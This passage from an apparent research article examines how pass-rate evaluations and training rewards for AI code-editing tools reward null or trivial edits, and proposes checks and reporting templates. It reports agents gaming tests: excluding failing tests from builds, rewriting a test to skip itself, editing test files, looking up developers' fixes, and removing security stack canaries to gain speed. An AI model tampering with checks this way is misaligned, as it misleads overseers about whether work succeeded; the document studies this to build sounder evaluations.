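|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% | 10% |
| OpenRewrite | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

OpenRewrite applies fixed rules, so it cannot improvise around a failing test as the agents did. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the build settings to exclude two failing tests. In another, GPT-4.1 rewrote a test to skip itself on newer versions of Java. The coverage rule also exposed a subtler failure by o3-mini, in which a central part of an application no longer loaded but the test passed because the program caught the error and logged it.

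May and colleagues chose the five-point limit by classifying 50 attempts by hand. Legitimate migrations lost less than 2.5 points, and every loss above five points came from a shortcut. But many shortcuts lose less than five points, so they still pass.

The coverage percentage doesn't always drop when an agent deletes a troublesome module. Suppose the tests cover 7,000 of a project's 10,000 lines. If the agent deletes a 1,000-line module of which 700 lines were covered, along with its tests, coverage is 6,300 out of 9,000, still 70%. Deleting untested code raises the percentage. It is safer to copy the original test files and test build settings back into the edited project, and to compare the names of the tests that ran with the original list.

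### Models that look for broken refactorings

A model can also read an edit and judge whether it changes behaviour. This catches some faults that compile and that few test suites would reach. In one example from Gheyi and colleagues, a Java program prints the first item of a list only if a condition holds. The code editor IntelliJ IDEA moved the printing into a new method and passed the first item to it as an argument. Java evaluates arguments before it calls a method, so the edited program crashed on an empty list even when the condition was false.

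Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 such errors made by the refactoring tools in three code editors. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of them, and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B recognised 80.5%. But the programs had at most 28 lines, and 185 of the errors were compile errors, which a compiler would catch anyway. The other 41 were changes in behaviour, and GPT-5.4 caught at least 27 of these, since it missed 14 cases in total. Every case was faulty, so a detector that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

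Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, applied the idea to 217 edits by the Python refactoring tool Rope. They gave GPT-OSS-20B only the changed lines and a little surrounding code. The search found 13 distinct bugs in Rope, and Rope's developers accepted 12 of them. The model also raised false alarms, so someone had to check its findings. The expert whose judgements served as the standard saw only the same code, so both could have missed damage elsewhere in the project.

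The prompt told the model to ignore changed comments and treat consistent renames as safe. These rules are reasonable for finding bugs, but they make the check most lenient towards the edits most likely to be trivial. Consistent renames are also occasionally unsafe. In Python, renaming a method called `__new__` changes how the program creates objects, because Python calls the method by that exact name.

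Waseem and colleagues screened 1,455 Java refactorings for damage elsewhere in a project and rated only eight low-risk. Their rules mainly check for changed interfaces and dependencies. Renaming a local variable changes neither, so a cautious reviewer using such a screen would tend to approve it.

### Which checks to run

| Check | What it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the original tests and compare the list of tests run | Exposes deleted, skipped and excluded tests | A short script |
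| Coverage of the edited lines | Shows where a pass means nothing | One extra test run |
| Generated inputs | Finds changes in behaviour that the tests miss | Describing valid inputs |
| Mutation score | Shows which faults the tests would miss | Many test runs |
| A model reading the edit | Picks out suspicious edits for a person to check | False alarms |
| Proof of equivalence | Covers every input | Rarely practical for whole programs |

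The first two checks need little enough time and compute to run in every evaluation. Evaluations of refactoring or optimisation should use generated inputs whenever the edited code can run by itself. The evaluator can calculate the mutation score once, when building the benchmark, and reuse the improved tests for every system. Model readers and proofs are suitable for samples, or for code where a mistake would have serious consequences.

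All of these checks show, with varying confidence, that an edit did no harm. An evaluator should require this before giving any credit, but give credit only for passing a target check or improving an outcome measure. Scored this way, the tool that renamed a variable 99 times without breaking anything gets 0, and the tool that restructured the code gets 60.

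## Using the criterion as a target for training or search

A score in a results table can mislead readers. When developers train a model on the score, or a search program uses it to decide which edits to keep, it also affects how the tool edits code.

### Why the safest edit gets the highest reward

Let *a* be the ambition of an edit, from 0 for the null edit to 1 for the most thorough change the task allows. Let *p(a)* be the chance that an edit of that ambition compiles and passes the tests. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, the average reward is *p(a)*. In refactoring and optimisation, the null edit passes, so *p(0)* is 1. As *a* rises, *p* falls because a larger edit can introduce more errors. The average reward is therefore greatest at *a* = 0.

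Rewarding improvement as well can fix this, depending on how the developers combine the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p(a)* = 1 − 0.6*a* and that a passing edit has a speedup of 1 + *a*. The last four columns give the average reward under four rules, all of which give a failing edit zero.

| Ambition | Speedup if it passes | 1 for a pass | 1 + speedup | Speedup | Speedup − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
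| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 1.91 | 1.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The null edit is still the best choice under the second rule, even though that rule includes speed. Unchanged code gets 1 point for passing and 1 for running at its old speed, so an ambitious edit risks 2 points to gain at most 1 more. In this example, the best ambition rises above zero only if the boldest edits make the program more than 2.2 times as fast. Rewarding the speedup alone moves the best ambition to about 0.33, and rewarding only the gain over the original moves it to about 0.83. *FrontierRefactor*'s continuous score follows the second rule at half the scale for modified edits that pass, but its partial credit for failed edits makes ambition less risky.

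### One training step

Developers often train coding models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the others. *ReflexiCoder* (2026), which applies the method to models that correct their own code, gives the comparison as:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A is the advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

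Suppose a model makes eight edits in response to a refactoring request. Five are renames, and all of them pass the tests. The other three are real restructurings, and only one passes. Six of the eight edits get a reward of 1, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A passing edit has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, or +0.58, and a failing one has −0.75 / 0.433, or −1.73. The last two columns repeat the calculation with a target check, which requires that an edit also contain the requested change.

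| Edits | Reward, tests only | Advantage | Reward with target check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five renames | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |
| One restructuring that passes | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Two restructurings that fail | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Average of the three restructurings | 0.33 | −0.96 | 0.33 | +0.63 |

When the score uses tests alone, the step discourages restructuring, along with any other kind of edit that passes less often than the group average, however valuable it is when it works. Adding the target check makes the step encourage restructuring, even though the edits are the same.

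Once all eight of the model's edits are renames, every reward is 1 and no edit has an advantage, so the reward doesn't push the model back towards restructuring. Adding a timed speedup to the reward may not help. If the eight renames differ only by timing noise, dividing by σ magnifies that noise, and the rename that happens to time fastest gets an advantage of about +1.6 on average.

### What trained models did

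The most direct reports of copying come from work on models trained to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The model receives working code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write a faster version. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model of that name, reports that a smaller model in early experiments often copied the PyTorch code or wrapped it in other code. When all of the model's own kernels failed, these copies were probably the only attempts with a positive reward. If a copy is the only attempt that passes in a group of eight, its advantage is +2.65.

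The developers switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, but it sometimes combined only the simple steps and left the compute-heavy ones in PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, call this habit lazy optimisation. In one example, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of the time spent on the graphics processor. Their reward for a correct kernel was 1 + speedup, the second rule in the first table, with the speedup capped at 3. During training, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the original rose steadily, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stalled after about 100 steps. Unstable training could also have caused the stall, so they corrected for that first. Training became steadier, but the second share still stalled at about the same level until they changed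 the reward and filtered out low-impact attempts.

*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used the third rule, with the speedup as the reward and zero for failing any test. The model had to speed up assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions, that gcc had already optimised. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model passed the tests on 61.4% of programs, but at most a quarter of its answers were faster than the original. At least 36% therefore passed without a speedup, and many of those may have been near-copies, since the prompt included the original assembly. After training, 95.0% passed, and about three quarters of the programs ran at least 1.17 times as fast as the original, compared with the 1.00 that copying would give.

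A variant that added 1 for passing all the tests and gave partial credit for passing some reached an average speedup of 1.38 instead of 1.46. That fits the argument against the second rule, but the difference is within measurement uncertainty.

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) counted null edits. They trained a small model, Olmo3 7B, to apply developers' changes to Rust functions without rewriting more than necessary. An edit got 0.2 for building, up to 0.4 for pass-to-pass tests and up to 0.4 for fail-to-pass tests. They multiplied this total by a size factor, which was close to 1 for a null edit and 0.75 for an edit as large as the developer's.

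A null edit that builds and passes the old tests therefore scores about 0.6, while a fully successful edit the same size as the developer's scores 0.75. If failed attempts score zero, attempting a real edit is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 80% of the time. The trained model passed every test on only 18% to 25% of tasks, depending on which model had written the original function.

After training, 19.9% of the model's outputs were unchanged code. Zhong and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the size penalty, but the penalty would have had less effect if unchanged code had received nothing for building and passing old tests. The incentive was also weaker than the 0.6 suggests, because only 19% to 37% of the unchanged functions built, presumably because the rest of the project had already changed. The 19.9% was measured after training, so it doesn't show how much training raised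 the rate.

The penalty roughly halved the size of the edits, as intended, and slightly raised the pass rate on code by other models. But it also suppressed small changes that the task required. One task required replacing one error type with another throughout a function. The untrained model did this, but the trained model kept the old type and made an unrelated change.

Rewarding tests alone had a different effect in bug repair, where leaving the code unchanged fails the tests. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in working programs, so they knew the smallest possible fix. They measured how much more of the code a model changed than that fix required, on a scale where 0 means no excess. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only to pass the tests had an average excess of 0.189. Adding a penalty for excess changes cut this to 0.050 and raised the pass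 rate from 73.5% to 78.2%. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) also reports that encouraging smaller repairs did not make them less correct. A reward for passing tests therefore favours trivial edits on tasks where such edits pass, but not on every task.

None of these studies trained a model to refactor with tests as the only reward and counted renames before and after training. That experiment would take fairly little compute with a small model and the renaming test. Until someone runs it, the prediction that such a model would drift towards renames depends on the reward argument and the results for kernels.

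### Agents that exploit the tests

A model under the same pressure to pass may tamper with the tests or look up the answer instead. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, measured several such shortcuts before adding defences:

| Shortcut | How often it occurred | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the project's version history, which may contain the fix | 4.6% to 20.5% | Reduce the history to a single commit while the agent works |
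| Editing test files | 2.4% to 19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo changes to test files |
| Downloading the developers' fix | 1.9% | Block network access |

Some of these actions may have been innocent, since developers routinely read a project's history and update its tests. The benchmark ImpossibleBench measures the problem another way, by changing tests so that they contradict the written task. An agent that follows the instructions will then fail, so a pass is evidence that it prioritized the test over the task.

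*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes these shortcuts from the ordinary errors of weak tests. The final edit may be correct, but the agent obtained it in a way that would be unavailable or unacceptable in real work. The evaluator therefore has to examine the agent's actions as well as the edit, and the paper uses a second model to monitor the agent during training.

A timid edit such as a rename takes no shortcut and breaks no rule, and the evaluator can see from the edit alone that it is trivial. Timid editing and tampering also tend to appear on different tasks. Tampering helps most in bug repair, where the null edit fails. In refactoring, the agent can pass by doing almost nothing, so tampering helps only if the agent has broken something. Hiding the tests and blocking the network will therefore do little to prevent renames, and a target check won't reveal that an agent copied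 the developers' fix.

*LEGO-RL* also found that in 2.5% of cases the grading script itself applied the developers' fix, so the model would have received a reward whatever it did. Running the null edit through the grader before training would expose this fault.

### Labelling edits during a search

Genetic improvement is a kind of search that makes many altered versions of a program, scores them and builds further versions from the best. When a language model proposes the alterations, many of them do nothing. A search that accepts any passing edit would select a rename five times out of six from the eight edits in the training example.

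*LLM-Guided Genetic Improvement* (Even-Mendoza, Brownlee and colleagues, 2025) proposed labelling what each edit means before testing it. In their tool, PatchCat, a language model summarises the difference between the code before and after the edit in 15 words, and a small classifier then assigns the summary to one of 18 categories, such as a changed variable name or added exception handling. The search could skip the tests for categories that seldom help. So far they have only labelled existing edits, and they leave steering the search to future work.

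PatchCat labelled 2,711 of 3,232 edits "No change" and 57 as renames of a variable, class or object. Renames therefore appear rare compared with null edits, though the labels are rough. About 37% of the suggestions contained no code, which inflates the "No change" count. On 218 edits from other datasets, PatchCat's label matched a person's 66% of the time. Its most common mistake was to label unchanged code as added dead code, which would do little harm because a search should discard both.

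The proposal would probably not filter out renames. Even-Mendoza and colleagues count unchanged code and dead code as edits without effect, but not renamed variables. They also suggest favouring categories of edits that often pass the tests and seldom have no effect. If a search counted renames as having an effect, this rule would favour them because they often pass the tests, just as a pass-only reward does. The renaming test is a better first filter for local variables because it needs no language model and makes fewer mistakes. Labels are more useful for the remaining edits, where the search has to distinguish between kinds of change.

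### How each remedy can fail

| Remedy | What it discourages | How a model could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward for a null edit | Returning the code unchanged | Rename one variable |
| Bonus for larger edits | Small edits | Add unnecessary code |
| Penalty for larger edits | Needless rewriting | Return the code unchanged if that still gets some reward |
| Target check | Edits that miss the request | Make the smallest change that the check recognises |
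| Outcome measure | Edits with no measured benefit | Exploit noise, or give up something that nobody measures |

*Harness-R1* (2026) trains a model to edit the software that runs an agent, and gives zero reward to edits that change nothing. This can be enough in that setting because the reward for every other edit depends on how well the agent then performs.

An edit-size bonus is the worst of these remedies, because models already make edits that are too large. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 repaired a one-line bug by adding 60 lines of checks and conversions that no test required. Among 530 oversized repairs that passed, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks.

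A target check can also fail because of how developers combine it with the rest of the reward. *Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning* (2024) trained a model to extract methods, using a reward that summed separate scores for valid syntax, compiling, and an extraction that RefactoringMiner could detect. Unchanged code still earns the first two scores. Multiplying the scores, with a zero for a missing extraction, would give unchanged code a total reward of zero.

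Code-quality measures can reward a rename. In a worked example from *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025), an agent renames the function `load_data` to `read_data` and gets a reward of 1.924, of which 1.5 comes from reducing the number of warnings from five to two. The paper presents this reward as guidance during training, not as a replacement for measuring whether the task succeeded.

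Outcome rewards are the most promising, but they need better measurements than a benchmark does, because training uses each noisy result directly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast solutions to contest problems, rather than edit existing code. When they added running time to the reward and changed nothing else, the share of solutions that were correct and as fast as the top 30% of human ones rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, too short to separate fast programs from slow ones reliably. Timing programs on the same machines that ran the training shifted the ranking of unchanged code by an average of 41 percentile points. With longer tests, separate machines for timing and a better reward, the share of correct and fast solutions reached 30.9% for their 32-billion-parameter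 model, compared with 13.7% for training on correctness alone.

Even an accurate measure of speed leaves out other things that matter. Wei and colleagues examined how Claude Opus 4 sped up assembly code. One of its methods was to remove stack canaries, values that help a program detect certain attacks on its memory. The program runs faster and passes the same tests, but it is less secure.

Extra terms in the score can also penalise useful edits. To discourage lazy optimisation, Liu and colleagues added the share of graphics-processor time that the edited program spends in the model's kernels. A kernel that takes over the whole calculation without speeding it up scores 3, with 1 each for correctness, speedup ratio and share. A kernel that takes over half of the work and cuts its time to almost nothing doubles the program's speed, but its share is close to zero, so it also scores about 3. Their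 filter, which drops attempts with a share of 0.3 or less, would then discard this kernel. Such extreme cases are probably rare, and the method did produce more kernels with a real speedup.

Since any reward may have a gap like this, developers should keep at least one measure out of training. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) rewarded a computed quality score, and experts who compared the code without knowing which model had written it confirmed the improvement. Liu and colleagues compared their kernels with a harder baseline, the same PyTorch code optimised by PyTorch's own compiler. On one set of tasks, the share of their 14-billion-parameter model's kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline fell from 25.6% to 1.9%. GPT-5's share fell from 28.6% to 3.6%, so the drop was not limited to the model they had trained.

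A held-out measure stays useful only while nobody uses it to select models. If developers train twenty versions and release the one with the best human ratings, those ratings have become a target too, and the developers need fresh ratings to support their final claim.

Developers can find many of these gaps before training starts by running the control edits through the reward function. If a rename scores nearly as high as a good restructuring, the reward needs changing. During training, they can apply the renaming test to a sample of edits every hundred steps or so. If the share of matches and the reward rise together, that is an early sign that the model is learning to make trivial edits.

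## Reading a reported gain

People who buy or review a code-editing tool usually can't rerun its evaluation, so they have to decide how much to believe a claim such as "our tool's edits pass 94% of tests." If the task was refactoring, unchanged code would pass 100% of the tests, so the 94% shows only that the tool broke some of the code.

### Six questions for a pass rate

1. What would the null edit score? If the developers don't report it, the type of task usually gives the answer: zero for bug repair, and close to 100% for refactoring and optimisation.
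2. What is the denominator? "94% of tests" could mean that 94% of edits passed every test, or that the average edit passed 94% of its tests. If every edit failed three of its 50 tests, the second figure would be 94% and the first would be zero. It also matters whether the developers left out replies that contained no code or failed to compile.
3. How many of the passing edits are distinct and substantive? A hundred copies of one good edit are one good edit, and a hundred reworded comments are none.
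4. Did anyone verify the requested change? Among five models in Xu and colleagues' refactoring benchmark, between 18% and 93% of passing edits lacked it.
5. Did anyone measure the outcome? In *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making whole projects faster, most patches that passed the correctness checks showed no gain beyond noise.
6. Did the compared systems attempt equally ambitious edits, with the same number of tries? A cautious system will break less than a bold one, and a system with ten tries will pass more often than one with a single try.

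Readers can often answer the first two questions from a paper's methods section. To answer the third, they usually need to see the edits, so it helps a lot when developers release them.

### How far the real success rate can fall

Let *P* be the pass rate and *t* the share of passing edits that are null or trivial. The real success rate is then:

P(1 − t)

If nobody has measured *t*, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so real success could be anything from 0 to *P*. Even when *t* is known, the formula can overstate real success because it counts every nontrivial passing edit as a success, including edits that made the wrong change or broke something the tests don't cover.

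Two systems can easily swap places. These figures are invented:

| System | Pass rate | Trivial share of passing edits | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 40% | 56% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 72% |

System A leads System B by 14 points on pass rate (94% to 80%) but trails by 16 on real success. If none of B's passing edits were trivial, A would lead on real success only if less than about 15% (1 − 80/94) of its own passing edits were trivial. Ranking systems by pass rate is safe only when their shares of trivial edits are similar or the gap in pass rates is very large.

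Reading a small random sample of A's passing edits narrows the range considerably. If 10 out of 50 are trivial, the 95% interval for *t* runs from 11% to 33%, which puts A's real success between 63% and 83%.

### Passing 77% of the time

*Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2025), an early study of language models in this field, provides real figures for applying these questions. The study used Gin, a Java tool that searches for faster versions of a program by making many small edits. It compared Gin's conventional edits, which copy, delete, replace or swap statements, with edits written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and two smaller models, Mistral and TinyDolphin. For each model-written edit, Gin picked a random block of code from one of the methods where the program spends most of its time and prompted the model for five different implementations.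 The first one that Gin could parse replaced the original block.

Across five open-source projects, 77% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's edits passed the tests with the best prompt, compared with 12% of conventional edits. The rates were 31% for Mistral and 7% for TinyDolphin.

The null edit, an empty patch, should score about 100% here, because the researchers ran it on each project to check that the project worked with Gin. The pass rate is calculated over 1,000 sampled edits per project, including replies that Gin couldn't parse. On the Commons-Net project, Gin could parse only 836 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1,000 edits, and 825 passed, so a developer who counted only parsed edits could have reported 99% instead of 82.5%.

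The systems also attempted different kinds of edit. Swapping two statements at random nearly always changes what a program does, while a requested reimplementation is meant to keep the program's behaviour the same. A large gap in pass rates was therefore likely even if neither kind of edit improved anything.

The third question is the hardest to answer. Between 3% and 79% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's patches were unique, depending on the project and prompt, compared with 78% to 94% of the conventional ones. Brownlee and colleagues also found several kinds of "useless edits" in the logs, including unchanged code, edits to comments only, and repeated responses, but they don't say how many there were of each.

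These figures aren't enough to calculate the share of trivial edits. Ten passing patches with five distinct texts could be five good edits that each appeared twice, or one comment reworded five ways. The researchers removed only patches with identical text, so every rewording counts as unique. The uniqueness figures also include failing patches, which might be more varied than passing ones.

Their earlier pilot on one of the five projects, the video library JCodec, gives a better idea of the problem. Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, first removed every patch that was syntactically equivalent to the original code, and then reported results both with and without duplicates. Each row starts from 1,000 samples:

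| Kind of edit | Left after removing unchanged code | Passed | Distinct edits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, delete, replace or swap a statement | 967 | 91 | 80 |
| Insert a `break`, `continue` or `return` | 860 | 166 | 161 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, medium prompt | 645 | 292 | 154 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, detailed prompt | 606 | 230 | 110 |

With the medium prompt, 355 of the model's 1,000 samples were unchanged code. These should all pass the tests, so counting them would have raised the pass rate from 45% (292 of 645) to 65% (647 of 1,000). The 2025 paper doesn't describe filtering out unchanged code, so its 77% may well include some.

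The medium prompt produced 76% more passing edits than the insertions did, but slightly fewer distinct ones, so removing duplicates reverses the order of the two rows. The distinct count matters more for a search, which gains nothing from testing the same edit twice, while a developer who asks for one edit cares how often it works.

Even-Mendoza and colleagues sorted patches from these experiments into 18 categories, but their "No change" share can't stand in for *t* either, because it pools three models and includes many replies with no code.

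That share also doesn't carry over to newer systems. *What Do AI Agents Actually Change?* (Dovhoshliubnyi, Soroush and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 18 categories to 216 pull requests in which coding agents tried to improve performance. Changed names were the largest category, at 37.0% of the 1,254 pieces of changed code classified. A renamed variable in one piece may be a side effect of a real speedup in another, so the 37.0% can't be read as the share of trivial edits. Agents also choose which changes to submit, while Gin's samples include everything the model returned.

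### The speed claim has its own evidence

The 77% would be worthless as a sign of improvement if the trivial share were near 100%, but Brownlee and colleagues based their claim about speed on a separate search that measured running time. The search started from the working program and repeatedly added a random edit to the current patch or removed one, keeping the result only if it passed the tests and ran faster. Each search covered ten methods, with 100 evaluations per method.

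The best improvement on all five projects came from a model-written edit:

| Project | Best saving | Model | Length of that model's search, relative to conventional edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons-Net | 69 ms | Mistral | 92 times |
| Gson | 220 ms | Mistral | 19 times |
| JUnit4 | 253 ms | Mistral | 22 times |
| JCodec | 1,595 ms | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 times |
| Karate | 9,109 ms | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.05 times |

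These savings were between 2 and 27 times as large as the best savings from conventional edits. Leaving a program unchanged or adding a comment can't really make it faster, so this result doesn't depend on how many of the edits were trivial.

The reported gain depends on the timing. The models had nine searches per project (three models with three prompts each), while the conventional edits had one. More of the models' edits also passed, so a large saving was more likely to appear among them through noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of 9,000 timings would look about 1.5 times as good as the best of 120. Even this generous estimate is below the smallest observed ratio, so the extra tries are unlikely to explain the result.

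A slow first measurement is a more serious worry. Gin timed the original program once at the start of each method's search, so an unusually slow run would make every later edit look faster. Timing each winning patch again, in alternation with the original, would show whether the gain is real.

The comparison also gave each search the same number of edits, but not the same amount of time. On Commons-Net, 1,000 conventional edits took 818 seconds, while Mistral's took 92 times as long. A conventional search given that much time might have matched Mistral's result. The strongest evidence for the models comes from Karate, where the saving was large and GPT-3.5 Turbo's search took almost no extra time.

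The pilot had the opposite result. On JCodec, the best conventional edit saved 508 ms and the best model-written one saved 395 ms. The later study added models and prompts, which may explain the difference, but a single best result from a random search is never very stable. The models' edits in the later study also had higher median savings, which is somewhat firmer evidence than the best result on each project.

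### A repair loop that reached 94.2%

*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) describes a tool that repairs failed refactorings. StarCoder2, an open model, refactored methods and classes from ten Java projects. When a refactoring failed, the tool first applied simple rule-based fixes, such as restoring a deleted import or adding a missing bracket. If the tests still failed, a second model explained the failure and StarCoder2 tried to repair it, for up to ten rounds.

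The pass rate over all refactorings rose from 68.4% before repair to 94.2% after, a gain of about 26 points. The paper's conclusion gives the starting rate as 66.1%, which makes the gain look like 28 points, but 66.1% is the median of the ten projects' pass rates.

The null edit would pass every time, because the researchers kept only methods whose tests passed on the original code. To guard against this, they ran the detector RefactoringMiner before counting any results and excluded every output in which it found no refactoring. Many evaluations lack such a safeguard.

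Excluding unchanged outputs also changes the denominator, and the paper doesn't report how many were excluded. Suppose StarCoder2 had returned 200 of 1,000 methods unchanged. A pass rate of 68.4% on the other 800 would mean 547 successes, or 55% of all requests. Counting the unchanged methods as passes would have given 75%.

It matters more whether the refactoring was still there after the repair. Cordeiro and colleagues told StarCoder2 to keep its repairs small and preserve the intended refactoring, but they don't report running RefactoringMiner again on the repaired code. Their tool accepted a repair if the project compiled and the tests passed.

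Restoring the original code would meet that standard, and it would often be the easiest repair. Incorrect or inconsistent renaming caused 15.3% of the failures the researchers sampled. A model can fix an incomplete rename by changing the remaining uses or by restoring the old name, but restoring the old name undoes the refactoring. The best version of the tool gave the model the old name by including a comparison of the original and refactored code in the prompt.

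| Stage | Pass rate so far | Was the refactoring still present? |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 68.4% | Detector found at least one |
| After fixes by rule | 80.3% | Not rechecked, but these fixes seldom could remove one |
| After up to ten rounds of repair | 94.2% | Not rechecked |

If every repair in the last stage had undone the refactoring, about 80% of all the outputs counted would have passed with a refactoring still in place. If none had, the figure would be 94.2%. The true figure is probably somewhere between. This range is much narrower than 0 to *P* because the first attempts were checked.

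Running the detector again on the original and final files would narrow it further. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) describes a similar repair loop that evaluates each revised candidate against the original source. This can reveal an undone refactoring if one of the checks looks for it.

The range covers only whether some refactoring is present. StarCoder2 was instructed to improve structure, readability and maintainability, but the detector would count a single renamed method as refactoring. The researchers acknowledge that pass rates don't measure readability or maintainability, so the study doesn't establish how many of the edits improved the code.

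The number of tries also matters. The 68.4% comes from one attempt, while the 94.2% comes from as many as eleven, with the tool stopping once the code passed the same tests used for scoring. Some failures would probably have disappeared if StarCoder2 had tried again. The closest test of this is a version of the tool that received the code comparison but no error messages or explanations. It repaired 23.6% of the failures left after the rule-based fixes, enough to bring the pass rate to about 85%. Adding error messages raised the repair rate to 39.7%, and adding explanations as well raised it to 70.8%, so the explanations seem to help a good deal. A version that requested fresh refactorings without feedback would show how much of the gain comes from retrying alone.

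Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. He compared 66 techniques for improving the quality of model-written code with a simple baseline, generating several candidates and keeping the one that code-analysis tools ranked best. By point estimate, 51 techniques improved on a single attempt. Only one clearly beat the baseline with the same number of model calls, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance. He ran all 66 on one mid-sized model, Gemma 4 31B, so other models might benefit more.

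### Does the score measure what its name suggests?

Researchers who design psychological tests use the term "construct validity" for how far a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. A test of refactoring ability has very little construct validity if an untouched file gets full marks.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, and 5.7% of the benchmarks concerned code generation, so current code benchmarks may do better or worse.

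Bean and colleagues recommend defining the tested ability precisely, measuring its parts separately, and controlling for unrelated skills that affect the score. For refactoring, that means reporting separately whether an edit broke the program and whether it made the requested change. They also recommend studying failures to see whether they reflect a lack of the ability or something else. With compile-and-test scoring, passes need the same scrutiny. None of their eight checklists includes reporting the score of an empty answer, but Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks does.

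A direct measure of quality can have the opposite fault if it ignores whether the program works. Kadam cites a study in which effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a formula based on length and complexity, and had no code smells. Only 70 of the 628 studies in his own review measured any aspect of quality besides the one their technique was meant to improve. Readers of the other 558 can't tell whether, for example, an edit that made code more readable also made it slower or less secure.

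He recommends evaluating a technique with a different measure from the one that guided it, such as using developers' ratings to evaluate a tool that removes an analyser's warnings.

### A reporting template

The example column describes an invented refactoring tool whose edits "pass 94% of tests".

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Every request, including failed and empty replies | 200 requests, all counted |
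| Attempts | Tries per request, and whether the tool saw the tests | One try, tests hidden |
| Null score | Score of unchanged code on each measure | Tests 100%, target check 0% |
| Control-edit scores | Score of each control edit on each measure | Renaming one variable: tests 100%, target check 0% |
| Pass rate | Edits that compiled and passed every test | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| Trivial share | Null and trivial edits among those that passed, and the method of finding them | 41 of 188 (22%): 9 unchanged, 32 with only local names or layout changed |
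| Target check | Edits that passed the tests and made the requested change, with an interval | 120 of 200 (60%, 95% interval 53% to 67%) |
| Outcome | The property the edit was meant to improve, compared with the original code, with an interval | Later changes succeeded in 81% of 200 attempts on edited code and 78% of 200 on the original (difference 3 points, 95% interval −5 to 11) |

Of the passing edits, 27 were not trivial but failed the target check. Someone should read them, since a few may be good solutions that the check missed.

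In this example, the tool did what it was asked 60% of the time, and the evaluation didn't detect any effect on how easily people could change the code afterwards. The interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 11, so a developer would need a larger experiment to claim that the tool makes code easier to maintain.

For an optimisation tool, the outcome row would give the median speedup, its interval and the noise floor. The template is much shorter for bug repair because the fail-to-pass tests already serve as the target check.

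When comparing two systems, evaluators should fill in a column for each, using the same requests and number of tries. They should also report the interval for the difference between the systems, because the two systems' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. Publishing the edits lets readers check the share of trivial edits using their own definition, which matters most for renames, since reasonable people may disagree about whether those are trivial.
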